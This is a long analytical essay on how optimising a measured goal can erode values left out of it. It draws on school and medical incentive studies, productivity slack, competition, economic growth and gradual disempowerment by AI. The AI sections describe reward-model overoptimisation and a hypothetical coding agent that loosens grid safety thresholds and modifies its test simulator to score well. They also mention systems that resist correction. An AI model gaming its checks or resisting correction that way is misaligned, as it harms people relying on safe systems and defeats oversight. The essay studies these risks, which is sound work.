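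In the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 SD ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this lead came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exam. Exam scores rose by 0.14 SD. The effect was close to zero on a separate test in English and maths, which had no prizes attached and was mostly not multiple-choice. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, although headmasters reported more exam practice sessions. Pupils in the prize schools did better on the harder multiple-choice questions than on those that required a written answer, so some of the gain was probably exam technique.

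Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to the broader outcomes, and they note that harm might appear if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects on broader learning, and the difference between the effects on the two kinds of exam is not statistically significant.

The third test is the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a scheme that pays family doctors in the United Kingdom for meeting quality targets. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, puts the share of their income linked to the scheme at 25 per cent. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) compares how care changed over time for activities inside and outside the scheme. In the first year, achievement on the rewarded activities was significantly higher than expected.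 Between 2001 and 2007 care improved on every measure, rewarded or not, yet Doran and colleagues concluded that the gains from the payments seemed to have come at the expense of "small detrimental effects" on unrewarded care. An omitted value can therefore improve and still fall short of the level it would otherwise have reached.

This study has no randomised comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the two school trials. In a reply to a reader, Doran (2011) defended the link between the payments and the change in priorities. The four activities that practices carried out most reliably in 2002/3, before the scheme, were not among those the scheme later rewarded. Clinicians began to rank the rewarded activities higher just as the payments started, which he thought would be an extraordinary coincidence if the two were unrelated.

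### Why the unrewarded outcome rose, held or fell

The cases differ most clearly in whether the rewarded outcome helps produce the unrewarded one. In Andhra Pradesh, maths and language skills helped pupils learn science and social studies. This made the two outcomes cost complements in the terms used here, although the saving came from what pupils could already do, not from teaching becoming less tiring. In Kenya, much of the rewarded gain came from pupils turning up for an exam and answering it more skilfully, neither of which teaches a child much English. In the British scheme, checking one patient's blood pressure does nothing for another patient's back pain, but both take up time in the same surgery.

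The starting level of effort matters too. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite an earlier survey which found that, on any given day, 25 per cent of India's primary teachers were absent and less than half were teaching. They argue that when teachers put in so little effort, a bonus can add more effort than it misdirects. The bonus didn't improve attendance, but 16 per cent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had held extra classes outside school hours, against 5 per cent in the comparison schools. Those classes took no time from science lessons. Exam practice in Kenya also usually took place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, which may be why it did so little damage.

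Muralidharan and Sundararaman add that Indian schooling already centres on exams, so teaching to the test differs less from ordinary good teaching than it would elsewhere. A shift towards the test therefore does less harm there.

The size of the reward doesn't fully explain the different results. A third of a month's salary is about 3 per cent of a year's pay, so the Indian and Kenyan rewards were similar in size, yet their effects differed. The British payments were much larger, which may partly explain the loss, but that scheme also differed in country, profession and design. Glewwe and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results differ from the Indian ones because of the setting, the tests or the form of the incentive. They mention that rewarding a whole school's average may prompt low-effort ways of raising the score, while a strong individual reward may prompt real teaching.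 The Indian results give this some support, since after two years the individual bonus had raised maths and language scores by 0.28 SD and the school bonus by 0.15 SD.

### When the optimiser can exchange one input for another

All three schemes involved people who could do little to change which inputs they had. A doctor can spend more time on one patient and less on the next, but can't turn waiting-room space into more time. The main objection to independence is that a strong optimiser has many more ways of converting inputs. Money buys land, land can hold solar panels or a data centre, electricity runs computers, and computing power earns money. A strong optimiser may therefore draw on the same pool of inputs for values that look separate to a weak one.

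The rota program can't do anything with the hospital's paintings, but a program that controls the whole budget can sell them and hire surgeons. Whether art and surgery draw on the same resources depends on what the optimiser controls, so it makes little sense to call two values independent without specifying the optimiser. The second half of the procedure therefore has to be repeated whenever the optimiser gains a new power to buy, sell, build or persuade.

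The usual reply is that conversion has costs and legal limits. Both are real, but they don't protect omitted values equally well.

Suppose again that x and y each have an input budget of ten, and that the optimiser can turn each unit of y's input into k units of x's input, using up q units of x's own input on transport or paperwork. Then x can reach 10 + (k − q)(10 − y). If k = 0.1 and q = 0, nine-tenths of the converted input is lost. The optimiser converts it anyway, because its objective gives y no weight, and ends with x = 11 and y = 0, having gained one unit of x for ten units of y. A low conversion rate alone therefore doesn't protect y, and it makes the trade worse for everyone who cares about y.

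Only a loss of x can stop the optimiser from converting y into x. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.15, each conversion loses more x than it gains, so y stays at 10. But if the optimiser finds a method that uses less x and q drops to 0.07, it converts everything, and the result is x = 10.3 and y = 0. In this simple version, y doesn't decline gradually, so there is no early warning. Even if y had held steady for years, that would have shown only that conversion didn't yet produce more x than it used. If each further conversion uses more x than the last, y falls more gradually and may stop falling before it reaches zero.

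Legal limits, by contrast, can make conversion impossible at any price. A donor may have left the paintings on condition that the hospital never sells them, and planning law can keep a park from becoming a warehouse. Ownership also helps protect inputs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee with a bonus for output neglects the machines, while a contractor who owns them looks after them. If someone who cares about y owns its inputs, an optimiser can buy them only if that person agrees to sell.

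Such limits work only if the optimiser is subject to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that contracts between people always leave things out, and work as well as they do because law and custom fill the gaps. Law and custom don't fill the gaps in an AI system's objective unless somebody builds the system to take account of them, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a research programme to do that. They also discuss systems that could manipulate people or rewrite their own objectives, though they call this part of their analysis speculative. For such a system, a legal limit is another obstacle to overcome when the gain is worth the effort. Institutions already treat some limits this way. For example, a hospital that wants to sell a bequest can sometimes ask a court to lift the donor's condition.

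## Checking how much can be gained before anything has to be given up

Even when two values draw on the same input and the optimiser can move it freely between them, they conflict only once there is no unused or wasted input left. A weak optimiser may never reach that point, so an objective that is harmless when a weak system pursues it can be disastrous when a stronger one does.

### The price of the last unit

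Suppose people value x and y equally, and the world can supply any combination with x² + y² ≤ 100. At present x = 3 and y = 4, which uses 25 of the 100. An optimiser that scores only x leaves y at 4 as long as lowering y would not help it raise x.

x can rise to 9.17 while y stays at 4, because 9.17² + 4² is about 100, the limit on x² + y². Any further increase in x lowers y, and raising x to its maximum of 10 reduces y to zero. On the frontier, a small increase in x lowers y by about x ÷ y times as much, a ratio that rises steeply as y approaches zero.

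| x | y | Price of more x, in units of y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 9.17 | 4 | 2.3 | 13.2 |
| 9.5 | 3.1 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 7 | 11.3 |
| 9.99 | 0.45 | 22 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 0 | no limit | 10 |

An optimiser that can reach 90 per cent of the highest score takes nothing from y, but one that can reach 99 per cent takes about two-thirds of it. Total value rises from 7 to 13.2 and then falls to 10, so people end up better off than at the start but worse off than they would have been with a slightly weaker optimiser.

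The example starts with a low level of y, which makes the outcome look milder than it might be in a world that already has plenty of the omitted value. Such a world has less room for free gains and more to lose. If it begins at x = 3 and y = 9, the free gains end at x = 4.36. The first trades after that still raise the total, because y falls by less than x rises. The total peaks at 14.1, when both values are 7.07, and then falls to 10, which is below the starting total of 12.

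The other is the curve of the frontier. With a straight limit, x + y ≤ 10, the optimiser could raise x from 3 to 6 without lowering y, and each further unit of x would then lower y by exactly one. The total would stay at 10 until y reached 0. On the curved frontier, y falls steeply near the end because diminishing returns make the last units of x the hardest to produce.

### How much slack real organisations have

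In the 1960s Harvey Leibenstein drew attention to what economists now call X-inefficiency, the output that a firm fails to get from the inputs it already has. The hospital's duplicate forms are an example. X-inefficiency differs from the loss that comes from putting inputs to the wrong use.

One way to estimate how much can be gained before anything has to be given up is to compare plants in the same narrow industry, such as saw-blade making, by their total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, finds that in American manufacturing a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry typically gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. If the weaker plant could match the stronger one, it could keep its output and release 48 per cent of its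 inputs for something else. Fox and Smeets find a wider gap in Denmark, where the ratio averages 3.27 across eight manufacturing and service industries.

These ratios are rough guides to slack. Part of the gap may reflect unmeasured inputs, such as more skilled workers or newer machines, which a weak plant would have to pay for. But the best plant in an industry probably has some slack too, which comparing existing plants can't reveal.

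An experiment gives better evidence, because it shows what happens when someone looks for slack. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which randomly selected Indian textile plants received free management consulting and were compared with other plants. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years the treated firms had opened more plants.

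The 2011 working paper by Bloom and colleagues put the productivity gain at 11 per cent. It studied 28 plants, belonging to 17 firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. All the plants received a month of diagnosis, and the treated ones then received four months of help adopting 38 standard practices. Staff learned to maintain machines regularly, record the cause of each breakdown, keep the factory floor tidy and log defects by shift, loom and design. Output and quality rose together, because fewer breakdowns and tracing faults to their source improve both. Annual profit rose by about $230,000, and the consulting would have cost the firms about $250,000 at commercial rates.

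The firms had typically been operating for 20 years without making these large gains. Many owners had never heard of the practices, or thought their quality was as good as that of other local firms and saw no reason to control it. Badly run firms survived competition because limits on managers' time made it hard for better firms to expand and take their business.

The experiment covered 17 firms in one industry, all of which agreed to take part, so it can't show how large the slack is in general. The owners valued output, quality and low inventories because all three bring profit. The main effects that Bloom and colleagues report are on productivity, delegation to managers and the use of computers, none of which measures how the weavers fared. The gains therefore show slack among things the owners already cared about. Whether an omitted value would also have gained depends on who decides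 how to use the freed time and money.

The evidence from firms is less reassuring about stronger optimisers. Slack of this size persists because human managers are weak optimisers with limited time and information. A much stronger optimiser would find the same savings faster and run out of them sooner.

### Competition as an optimiser

In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how competition can act as an optimiser without a single machine or manager in charge, even when nobody involved likes the result. He takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch, an ancient god, stands for the forces that make civilisation cruel.

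In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more. Some rats then give up art to spend longer looking for food, and fewer of them die. After some generations no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out. Art and foraging always competed for the same hours, but this didn't matter while food was plentiful. When food became scarce, survival became the objective and art became the omitted value.

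Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, in two-income families bidding for houses near good schools, and in countries that cut taxes to attract business. Each time, somebody gains an advantage by giving up a value that others still hold, and the others have to do the same or lose. Once all have done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, and the value is gone.

Since the world still contains art, he asks what holds the process back, and gives four answers:

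1. *Excess resources.* He compares the present to the time just after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the animals that find it have more food than they can eat. This is slack in the sense used here.
2. *Physical limits.* A slaveholder who starves people or keeps them from sleeping finds that they produce less. The omitted value is partly an input to the specified one, so cutting it stops paying at some point.
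3. *Utility maximisation.* A coffee grower has to please the people who buy the coffee and attract people to pick it. Competition for profit then serves some of their values as a side effect.
4. *Coordination.* Laws, guilds, professional codes and friendships can punish those who gain by sacrificing a value that everyone wants to keep.

He considers the first three unreliable. The coffee grower's customers lose their protection if a pesticide raises the yield but makes them ill without their knowing why. The pickers lose theirs if a baby boom produces five applicants for every job, or if someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply. New technology can also weaken physical limits. People can have only so many children, which slows any group that tries to outbreed the rest, but a mind running on a computer could copy itself whenever spare hardware was available. The copies would use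 up excess resources far faster than any human population could.

This is a good account of how slack might disappear, but it needs two conditions that don't always hold. The first is strong competition. The Indian textile industry had competitors, but its slack lasted for decades. Alexander allows for this, citing corporate welfare and bad scientific practice as cases where the pressure is too weak to make institutions improve.

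The other condition is that something pushes the world towards competitiveness once it reaches the frontier. *Moloch and the Pareto Optimal Frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a frontier between what humanity ultimately values and what wins competitions. Far from the frontier, both can rise. At the frontier, one can rise only if the other falls, and the post predicts that competitiveness will rise at the expense of what people value. A commenter replied that nothing in the diagram implies this, and that the world might just as well move towards what people value. The commenter is right about the diagram. The prediction depends on Alexander's argument that those who sacrifice more will outlast those who sacrifice less, which is a claim about selection and needs its own evidence.

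Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes that claim. It argues that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. That may be true in a market or a village, where a little goodwill can support rules that bind everyone. A small concern has much less effect when it is only one term in a single optimiser's objective. In the worked example, suppose the optimiser gives y one-twentieth of the weight it gives x. It stops at x = 9.99 and y = 0.5, where gaining more x would use up y at a rate of 20 units per unit of x. By then it has given up seven-eighths of the original four units of y. To keep all four, it would have to give y about 0.44 times the weight it gives x.

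### Where the turn comes for AI systems

In the worked example, total value rises and then falls as the optimiser gets stronger. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same pattern in AI training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for the human judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

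The proxy score, from the small reward model, kept rising, while the true score, from the large one, rose and then fell. In one method, the language model wrote many answers and the one with the highest proxy score was kept. The formula fitted to this method's gain in the true score was d(α − βd), where d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Larger proxy reward models, and more data to train them on, made the decline less severe.

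These curves are old now, and they don't show that values compete for resources. The language model had no budget to divide between specified and omitted values. The score fell because the small reward model made errors, and strong optimisation selected the answers where those errors were largest. Scarcity and a flawed proxy can each make a curve turn downward, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

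The railway junction showed that errors alone can do harm, and a toy case shows why the harm may come only under strong optimisation. Imagine 1,000 candidate models whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The proxy score equals true quality, except that one random model gets 20 extra points from a loophole. A model picked at random has an expected quality of 5, and one picked at random from the top 100 by proxy score has an expected quality of about 9.5. But the top scorer is the model with the loophole, so its expected quality is only 5. If using the loophole also does damage, the top scorer is worse on average than a random pick.

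Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise recent mathematics on this problem. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how often the error, meaning the proxy score minus the true score, takes extreme values. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme true scores, further optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm, in some cases without limit. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because an error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves out.

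They conclude that nobody can locate the turning point beforehand. Calculating it requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which in turn requires having the true goal in mathematical form. If developers had that, they wouldn't need a proxy. They advise developers to stop optimising early and leave a safety margin, or to limit the model's capacity.

Marklund and colleagues examine both sides of the turn. Their first theorem gives the minimum number of bits that a proxy must carry about people's preferences if a fully capable agent is to keep the result above a safety threshold:

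bits ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D(threshold, baseline)

Attainability is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one outcome. The baseline is roughly what people get when such an agent pursues an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are, and it grows as the baseline approaches zero. The designers have to say enough to pick out a safe outcome, and then fallbacks in case that outcome is unreachable.

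Their example is a coding agent for an electricity grid, which is scored on having few outages and on its code passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and modifies the simulator. They estimate that describing one future outcome for such a system might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

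That estimate depends on how rare safe outcomes are. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the formula gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer or single outcomes vastly harder to reach. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the minimum may hardly change.

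Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns the gains available before further optimisation starts to do harm. The agent begins with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. A parameter λ sets how hard it pursues the proxy, and the agent pays a penalty for moving away from its starting mix of policies. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy and some value of λ leave people better off than at the start. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may really be better than others. A crude proxy is enough to favour the better ones, provided the agent doesn't pursue it too hard.

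The theorem guarantees only that at least one crude proxy helps, so a given crude proxy may not. It doesn't give the size of the gain or a safe value of λ. Marklund and colleagues mention practical ways of limiting an agent, such as keeping a language model close to its original version during training or stopping training early. With either method, an agent too weak to do damage may also be too weak to do what people wanted it for.

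### Strong optimisers find new slack

If the Indian consultants could find so much in five months, a far more capable system might keep finding savings for a very long time. In the worked example, suppose a discovery raises the limit from 100 to 121. With y still at 4, x can now reach 10.25, a gain of 1.08. Reducing y to zero without the discovery would have added only 0.83. An optimiser with limited effort would do better to look for discoveries than to take away the omitted value.

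But a strong optimiser can make the discovery and take y as well, which brings x to 11. A steady supply of new slack could still delay the loss of y indefinitely. The next test, on growth, examines how far an expanding frontier helps the omitted value.

Having no slack left also limits how much more can be found. *Studies On Slack* (2020), a later essay on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, argues that the fastest improvement needs a balance between total competition and none. Without competition, a few animals might evolve eyes by chance, but eyes won't spread. Total competition can eliminate a promising change before it becomes useful. An optimiser that plans ahead can avoid this by reserving some resources for research, but that reserve would protect the rats' art only if the art somehow helped with the research.

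### Nobody can see the frontier in advance

In the worked example, y stays at exactly 4 while x triples. Then, at x = 9.17, the rate at which y falls as x increases jumps from zero to 2.3. As with the conversion of inputs, someone who watched only y would get no warning of the change.

A better check is to ask how the optimiser made its latest gain. A rota program that adds operations by abolishing forms is using slack, while one that adds them by shortening ward rounds has begun trading along the frontier, even if patients haven't complained yet. Comparisons with similar organisations also help, as the gaps between plants do. Neither method needs a formula for everything people value, so the impossibility that Maier and colleagues describe doesn't rule them out. But someone must have thought of the omitted value and be measuring it, and both methods detect the loss shortly after it begins.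 That is good enough when people can reverse the loss. Maier and colleagues are worried about cases where they can't, because the system has by then become able to resist correction.

In those cases, leaving a margin by stopping at x = 9 instead of 9.17 forgoes only 0.17 that could be gained without loss, while going on to 9.99 reduces total value by 2.7. But this comparison depends on the position of the frontier, which the people setting the margin don't know. In the world that began with nine units of y, an optimiser that stopped at x = 9 would already have taken more than half of them.

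Competition can also remove a margin. A firm that stops at 9 may lose its customers to one that goes to 9.9, and those customers may never see what the second firm gave up. Of the four restraints on Alexander's list, only coordination can stop the second firm from going that far, and it has to be in place before the slack runs out.

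## Checking whether growth leaves more for both

When discoveries keep enlarging the feasible set, an omitted value can rise even though it gets a smaller and smaller part of everything produced. The amount that goes to a value is its share of the total multiplied by the total:

amount = share × total

Suppose total output grows by 3 per cent a year for 50 years, reaching 4.4 times its original size. If the share of output devoted to a value shrinks by 2 per cent a year, it falls to 36 per cent of its original level, but the amount devoted to that value rises to 1.6 times the original. If the share shrinks by 5 per cent a year, it falls to 8 per cent of its original level and the amount falls to a third. The amount stays constant when the share shrinks by about 2.9 per cent a year.

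Both rates can change, so past growth in the amount is weak evidence that it will keep growing. If the share shrinks by 2 per cent a year for 25 years and then by 6 per cent a year, the amount is 26 per cent above its starting level after 25 years and 44 per cent below it after 50.

The rule works best for things people want a certain quantity of, such as food or medicine. Some values depend instead on a person's share of the total. A voter's influence, for example, is a share of all the votes. A bidder whose income doubles while everyone else's quadruples has more money than before, but will probably lose the auction for a piece of land.

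### Unmeasured goods that rose with output

The last two centuries are the longest test of whether growth helps values that nobody is optimising. Nobody runs the world economy to maximise gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, but firms and governments have pursued the sales, profits and output that contribute to it. GDP doesn't measure how long people live or whether their children survive.

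In 1800 roughly four children in ten died before the age of five, and now about four in a hundred do. Average life expectancy has risen from around 30 years to more than 70. About one adult in eight could read in 1820, compared with nearly nine in ten today. In the first countries to industrialise, people worked around 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and now work between 1,300 and 1,800.

Growth gave people more resources to pursue these values directly, but it doesn't explain all of the gains. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the increase came from measures such as vaccines, antibiotics and insect control, which poor countries could adopt without first becoming rich. Unions and legislation also did much to shorten working hours.

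*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) puts several of the missing goods on one scale by combining consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into a single figure, the level of consumption that would be worth as much as all four together. Across a broad range of countries, this figure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, but in the 13 countries with the most detailed data the two measures typically differ by around 35 per cent. Western Europe has about 67 per cent of American income per person but about 85 per cent of American welfare, because Europeans live longer, work less and have more equal incomes. Many poor countries are further behind on welfare than on income. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, finds that longer lives have added to the annual growth of welfare in recent decades.

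The high correlation is good evidence that the omitted goods and output have risen together. It is weaker evidence that raising output would raise the other goods, since countries with high output also have hospitals, schools and labour laws that people had to fight for. In an appendix, Jones and Klenow warn that their index relies on data from a single year and works poorly for countries in transition. The index also leaves out political freedom and the state of the natural environment.

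Economists have argued for fifty years about whether growth makes people happier. In 1974 Richard Easterlin found that richer people in a country report being happier than poorer ones. Yet average reported happiness in the United States had barely changed since the 1940s, even though incomes had risen. One explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours'. If so, happiness depends on a person's share of income, and growth cannot raise it for everybody.

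Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction rises with income about as steeply between countries as it does between people within one country. Satisfaction also tended to rise as countries grew, although the United States remained an exception. Easterlin answered that this rise reflected booms and recessions, and that over a decade or more, countries that grew faster didn't become happier faster. He and his colleagues later pointed to China, where consumption per person quadrupled between 1990 and 2010. Life satisfaction there fell for about the first half of that period and then only partly recovered.

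This dispute is mostly over whether an omitted value rose or stayed level. Apart from China's dip, neither side claims that growth made people unhappier. Part of the disagreement may come from the surveys, because answers on a scale that stops at 10 can't keep rising with income, which has no upper limit.

### Unmeasured goods that fell

Economists use the term natural capital for forests, soils, fisheries, clean air and other parts of nature that benefit people. According to the Dasgupta Review, which the British government commissioned and published in 2021, natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent between 1992 and 2014. Over the same period, produced capital per person, such as machines and buildings, doubled, and human capital per person, such as education and health, rose by about 13 per cent.

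Some of that decline comes from dividing nature among more people. World population grew by about a third over those years, so the total stock must have fallen by roughly a fifth. That is still a large loss in 22 years, and GDP growth did not reflect it. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the review, GDP counts increases in produced capital but not the depreciation of natural capital. A country that fells a forest and sells the timber therefore looks richer. The review estimates that governments also spend up to $6 trillion a year on subsidies that damage nature.

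Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who led the review, had found a similar pattern in poor regions in an earlier paper. He added up manufactured, human and natural capital and found that wealth per person fell in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa between 1970 and 2000, while the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, improved. So even a score that includes some of the missing goods can rise while the stock of capital that future goods depend on shrinks.

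Wild animals are the best-known case, but the size of the loss is in dispute. The Living Planet Index, which tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, shows a fall of almost 70 per cent over 50 years. The index is a geometric mean of the changes in many separate populations, so this doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the animals have gone. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (2025) explains that using a geometric mean makes the index sensitive to early declines that could end in extinction.

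If one species drops from 100 animals to 10 and another grows from 1,000 to 1,500, the Living Planet Index for the two falls by 61 per cent, although the total number of animals rises by 37 per cent. Buschke, Hagan and colleagues also show, in *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index*, that ordinary population fluctuations distort the index, with estimated errors of up to 9.6 per cent.

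Weighting matters even more. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, analysed 14,152 populations of 3,706 species. Well-studied regions and groups are overrepresented in the data, so they gave more weight to regions and groups with more species. The index fell by 58 per cent between 1970 and 2012 with this correction, and by 20 per cent without it.

The most serious objection comes from Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*. Other studies of the same data had found that growing and shrinking populations roughly balance. Toszogyova and colleagues traced the index's different result to several steps in its calculation that give declines more weight than increases. They don't conclude that wildlife is safe. Many populations had already suffered severe hunting and fishing in the nineteenth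 century, so a 1970 baseline leaves out earlier losses, and some recent growth is recovery from them. The evidence supports serious declines in particular groups, such as the 81 per cent fall that McRae and colleagues report for freshwater populations, but not a uniform collapse that follows output.

Some pollutants rose with output and then fell. Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations and factories increased until the early 1970s and are now more than 90 per cent lower, in an economy about four times as large. Economists call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve. Richer people cared more about clean air, but most of the decline came after the Clean Air Act of 1970 and later laws that forced companies to cut emissions. Global carbon dioxide emissions have kept growing, probably because the harm spreads to people in other countries and future generations, who can't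 vote on it.

### Working horses after the tractor

Working horses fared worse than any of these goods, because the economy stopped needing them. In 1920 American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules, close to the highest number ever. By 1958 they had fewer than 3.4 million, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to department figures cited by the farm news service Southeast AgNet (2026). The American economy more than tripled between 1920 and 1958, while the number of farm horses and mules fell by 87 per cent.

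Farmers switched because tractors did more work in less time and cost less to run. Csorba cites a study of southern farms in which using tractors instead of mules cut the operating expenses of some jobs by up to half. On his figures, the decline sped up from about 3 per cent a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6 per cent a year in the 1940s and 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1958. By 1956 two-thirds of the farms that still used working animals used them for fewer than ten days a year. Almost half of the horses and mules that left farms that year went to slaughterhouses, mostly to become dog and cat food.

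In 1910, a farmer who starved his horses couldn't plough, so his interest in the harvest protected them even if he didn't care about them. Tractors removed that protection. Total output kept growing, but the share that went to feeding and housing horses shrank much faster than output grew. People in the United States still keep several million horses, mostly for riding, racing and company, because they value the horses directly.

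The comparison with people is limited because horses couldn't own land, vote, strike or buy shares in tractor companies. Farmers also decided how many foals to breed, so some of the decline in horses came from fewer births. The number of horses also doesn't measure how well each one lived, and hauling a plough all day was a hard life.

### Why growth served people

People had advantages in the past two centuries that horses lacked, and an economy run by strong AI optimisers might not preserve those advantages. Like Scott Alexander's coffee grower, companies had to please their buyers, so their objectives included the things people paid for, such as medicine and books. Customers weren't paying companies to protect wild fish and clean air, which did badly until governments stepped in.

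The optimisation was also weak, as in the Indian textile mills, and smog built up slowly enough for people to notice it, study it and pass a law. The people who cared about the unmeasured goods could defend them using wages, votes and courts.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these protections all depend on economies, states and cultures needing people to do the work. If AI systems do the work instead, the protections could weaken even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

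Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and wages have been around 60 per cent of it for over a century. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers get paid to supply it, and the buyer can pay because somebody needs their work too. Without wages, most people would lose the money that makes companies respond to them.

States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues link that dependence to the spread of public education and voting rights. Even a dictator needs police from the population who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which get their money from sources such as oil and have less need to listen to their people.

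Culture had a similar limit. Ideas that ruined their believers' communities tended to disappear with those communities. An ideology that AI systems spread to one another could do more harm before it died out, because it wouldn't need healthy human believers.

They separate two outcomes, one concerning people's share of the economy and the other the amount they have. In *relative disempowerment*, people's wealth may keep rising while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever, with new tools and stronger ties between tribes, yet remain marginal in the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if suppliers stopped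 maintaining the infrastructure people need because serving AI paid better. Entertainment could be almost free while housing became unaffordable.

Part of the mechanism is the competition Alexander described. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that the obvious remedies shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.

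### Do people keep their share as owners?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control of the economy. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the people who own the capital. Even if AI systems are paid, copying them is so cheap that competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax what was left. He sees no competitive reason for companies to let AI systems own property, since an owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible without giving any of it away.

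He expects most people to lose out to a small group of owners, executives and officials, and calls this a concentration of power. He thinks it about ten times less likely that developers solve the technical problem of making AI systems do what people want and all humans lose power anyway. He also points out that a gradual process gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be an improvement, since people often make them badly.

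*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair point about timing, but a pause would postpone the problem more than solve it, because the argument depends on what AI systems can eventually do.

Defenders of the argument give several reasons to doubt that ownership will protect people. Property rights depend on the state that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will get by, while a pensioner who loses a pension may not, so a population that lives on capital or benefits has more to lose from a single bad decision. Most people also own very little capital, and ordinary savers have had few ways to invest in the leading private AI companies. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of the English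 aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth.

The aristocrats' example supports the idea that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee a share of the new one. But the new wealth went to other people, which is closer to Davidson's prediction than to a loss by everyone. On the evidence so far, his objection works against the claim that *all* people would be disempowered, though it does little to reassure somebody who owns no capital.

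### What the growth models imply

Growth models let us calculate both labour's share of output and the average wage when machines replace workers. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share, so the rule from the start of this section applies. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that a falling labour share can raise wages, because automation also raises output. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker.

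For example, suppose output per worker is k^(1−s), where k is capital per worker, set at 10, and s is labour's share.

| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| 40% | 3.98 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 6.31 | 1.26 |
| 5% | 8.91 | 0.45 |

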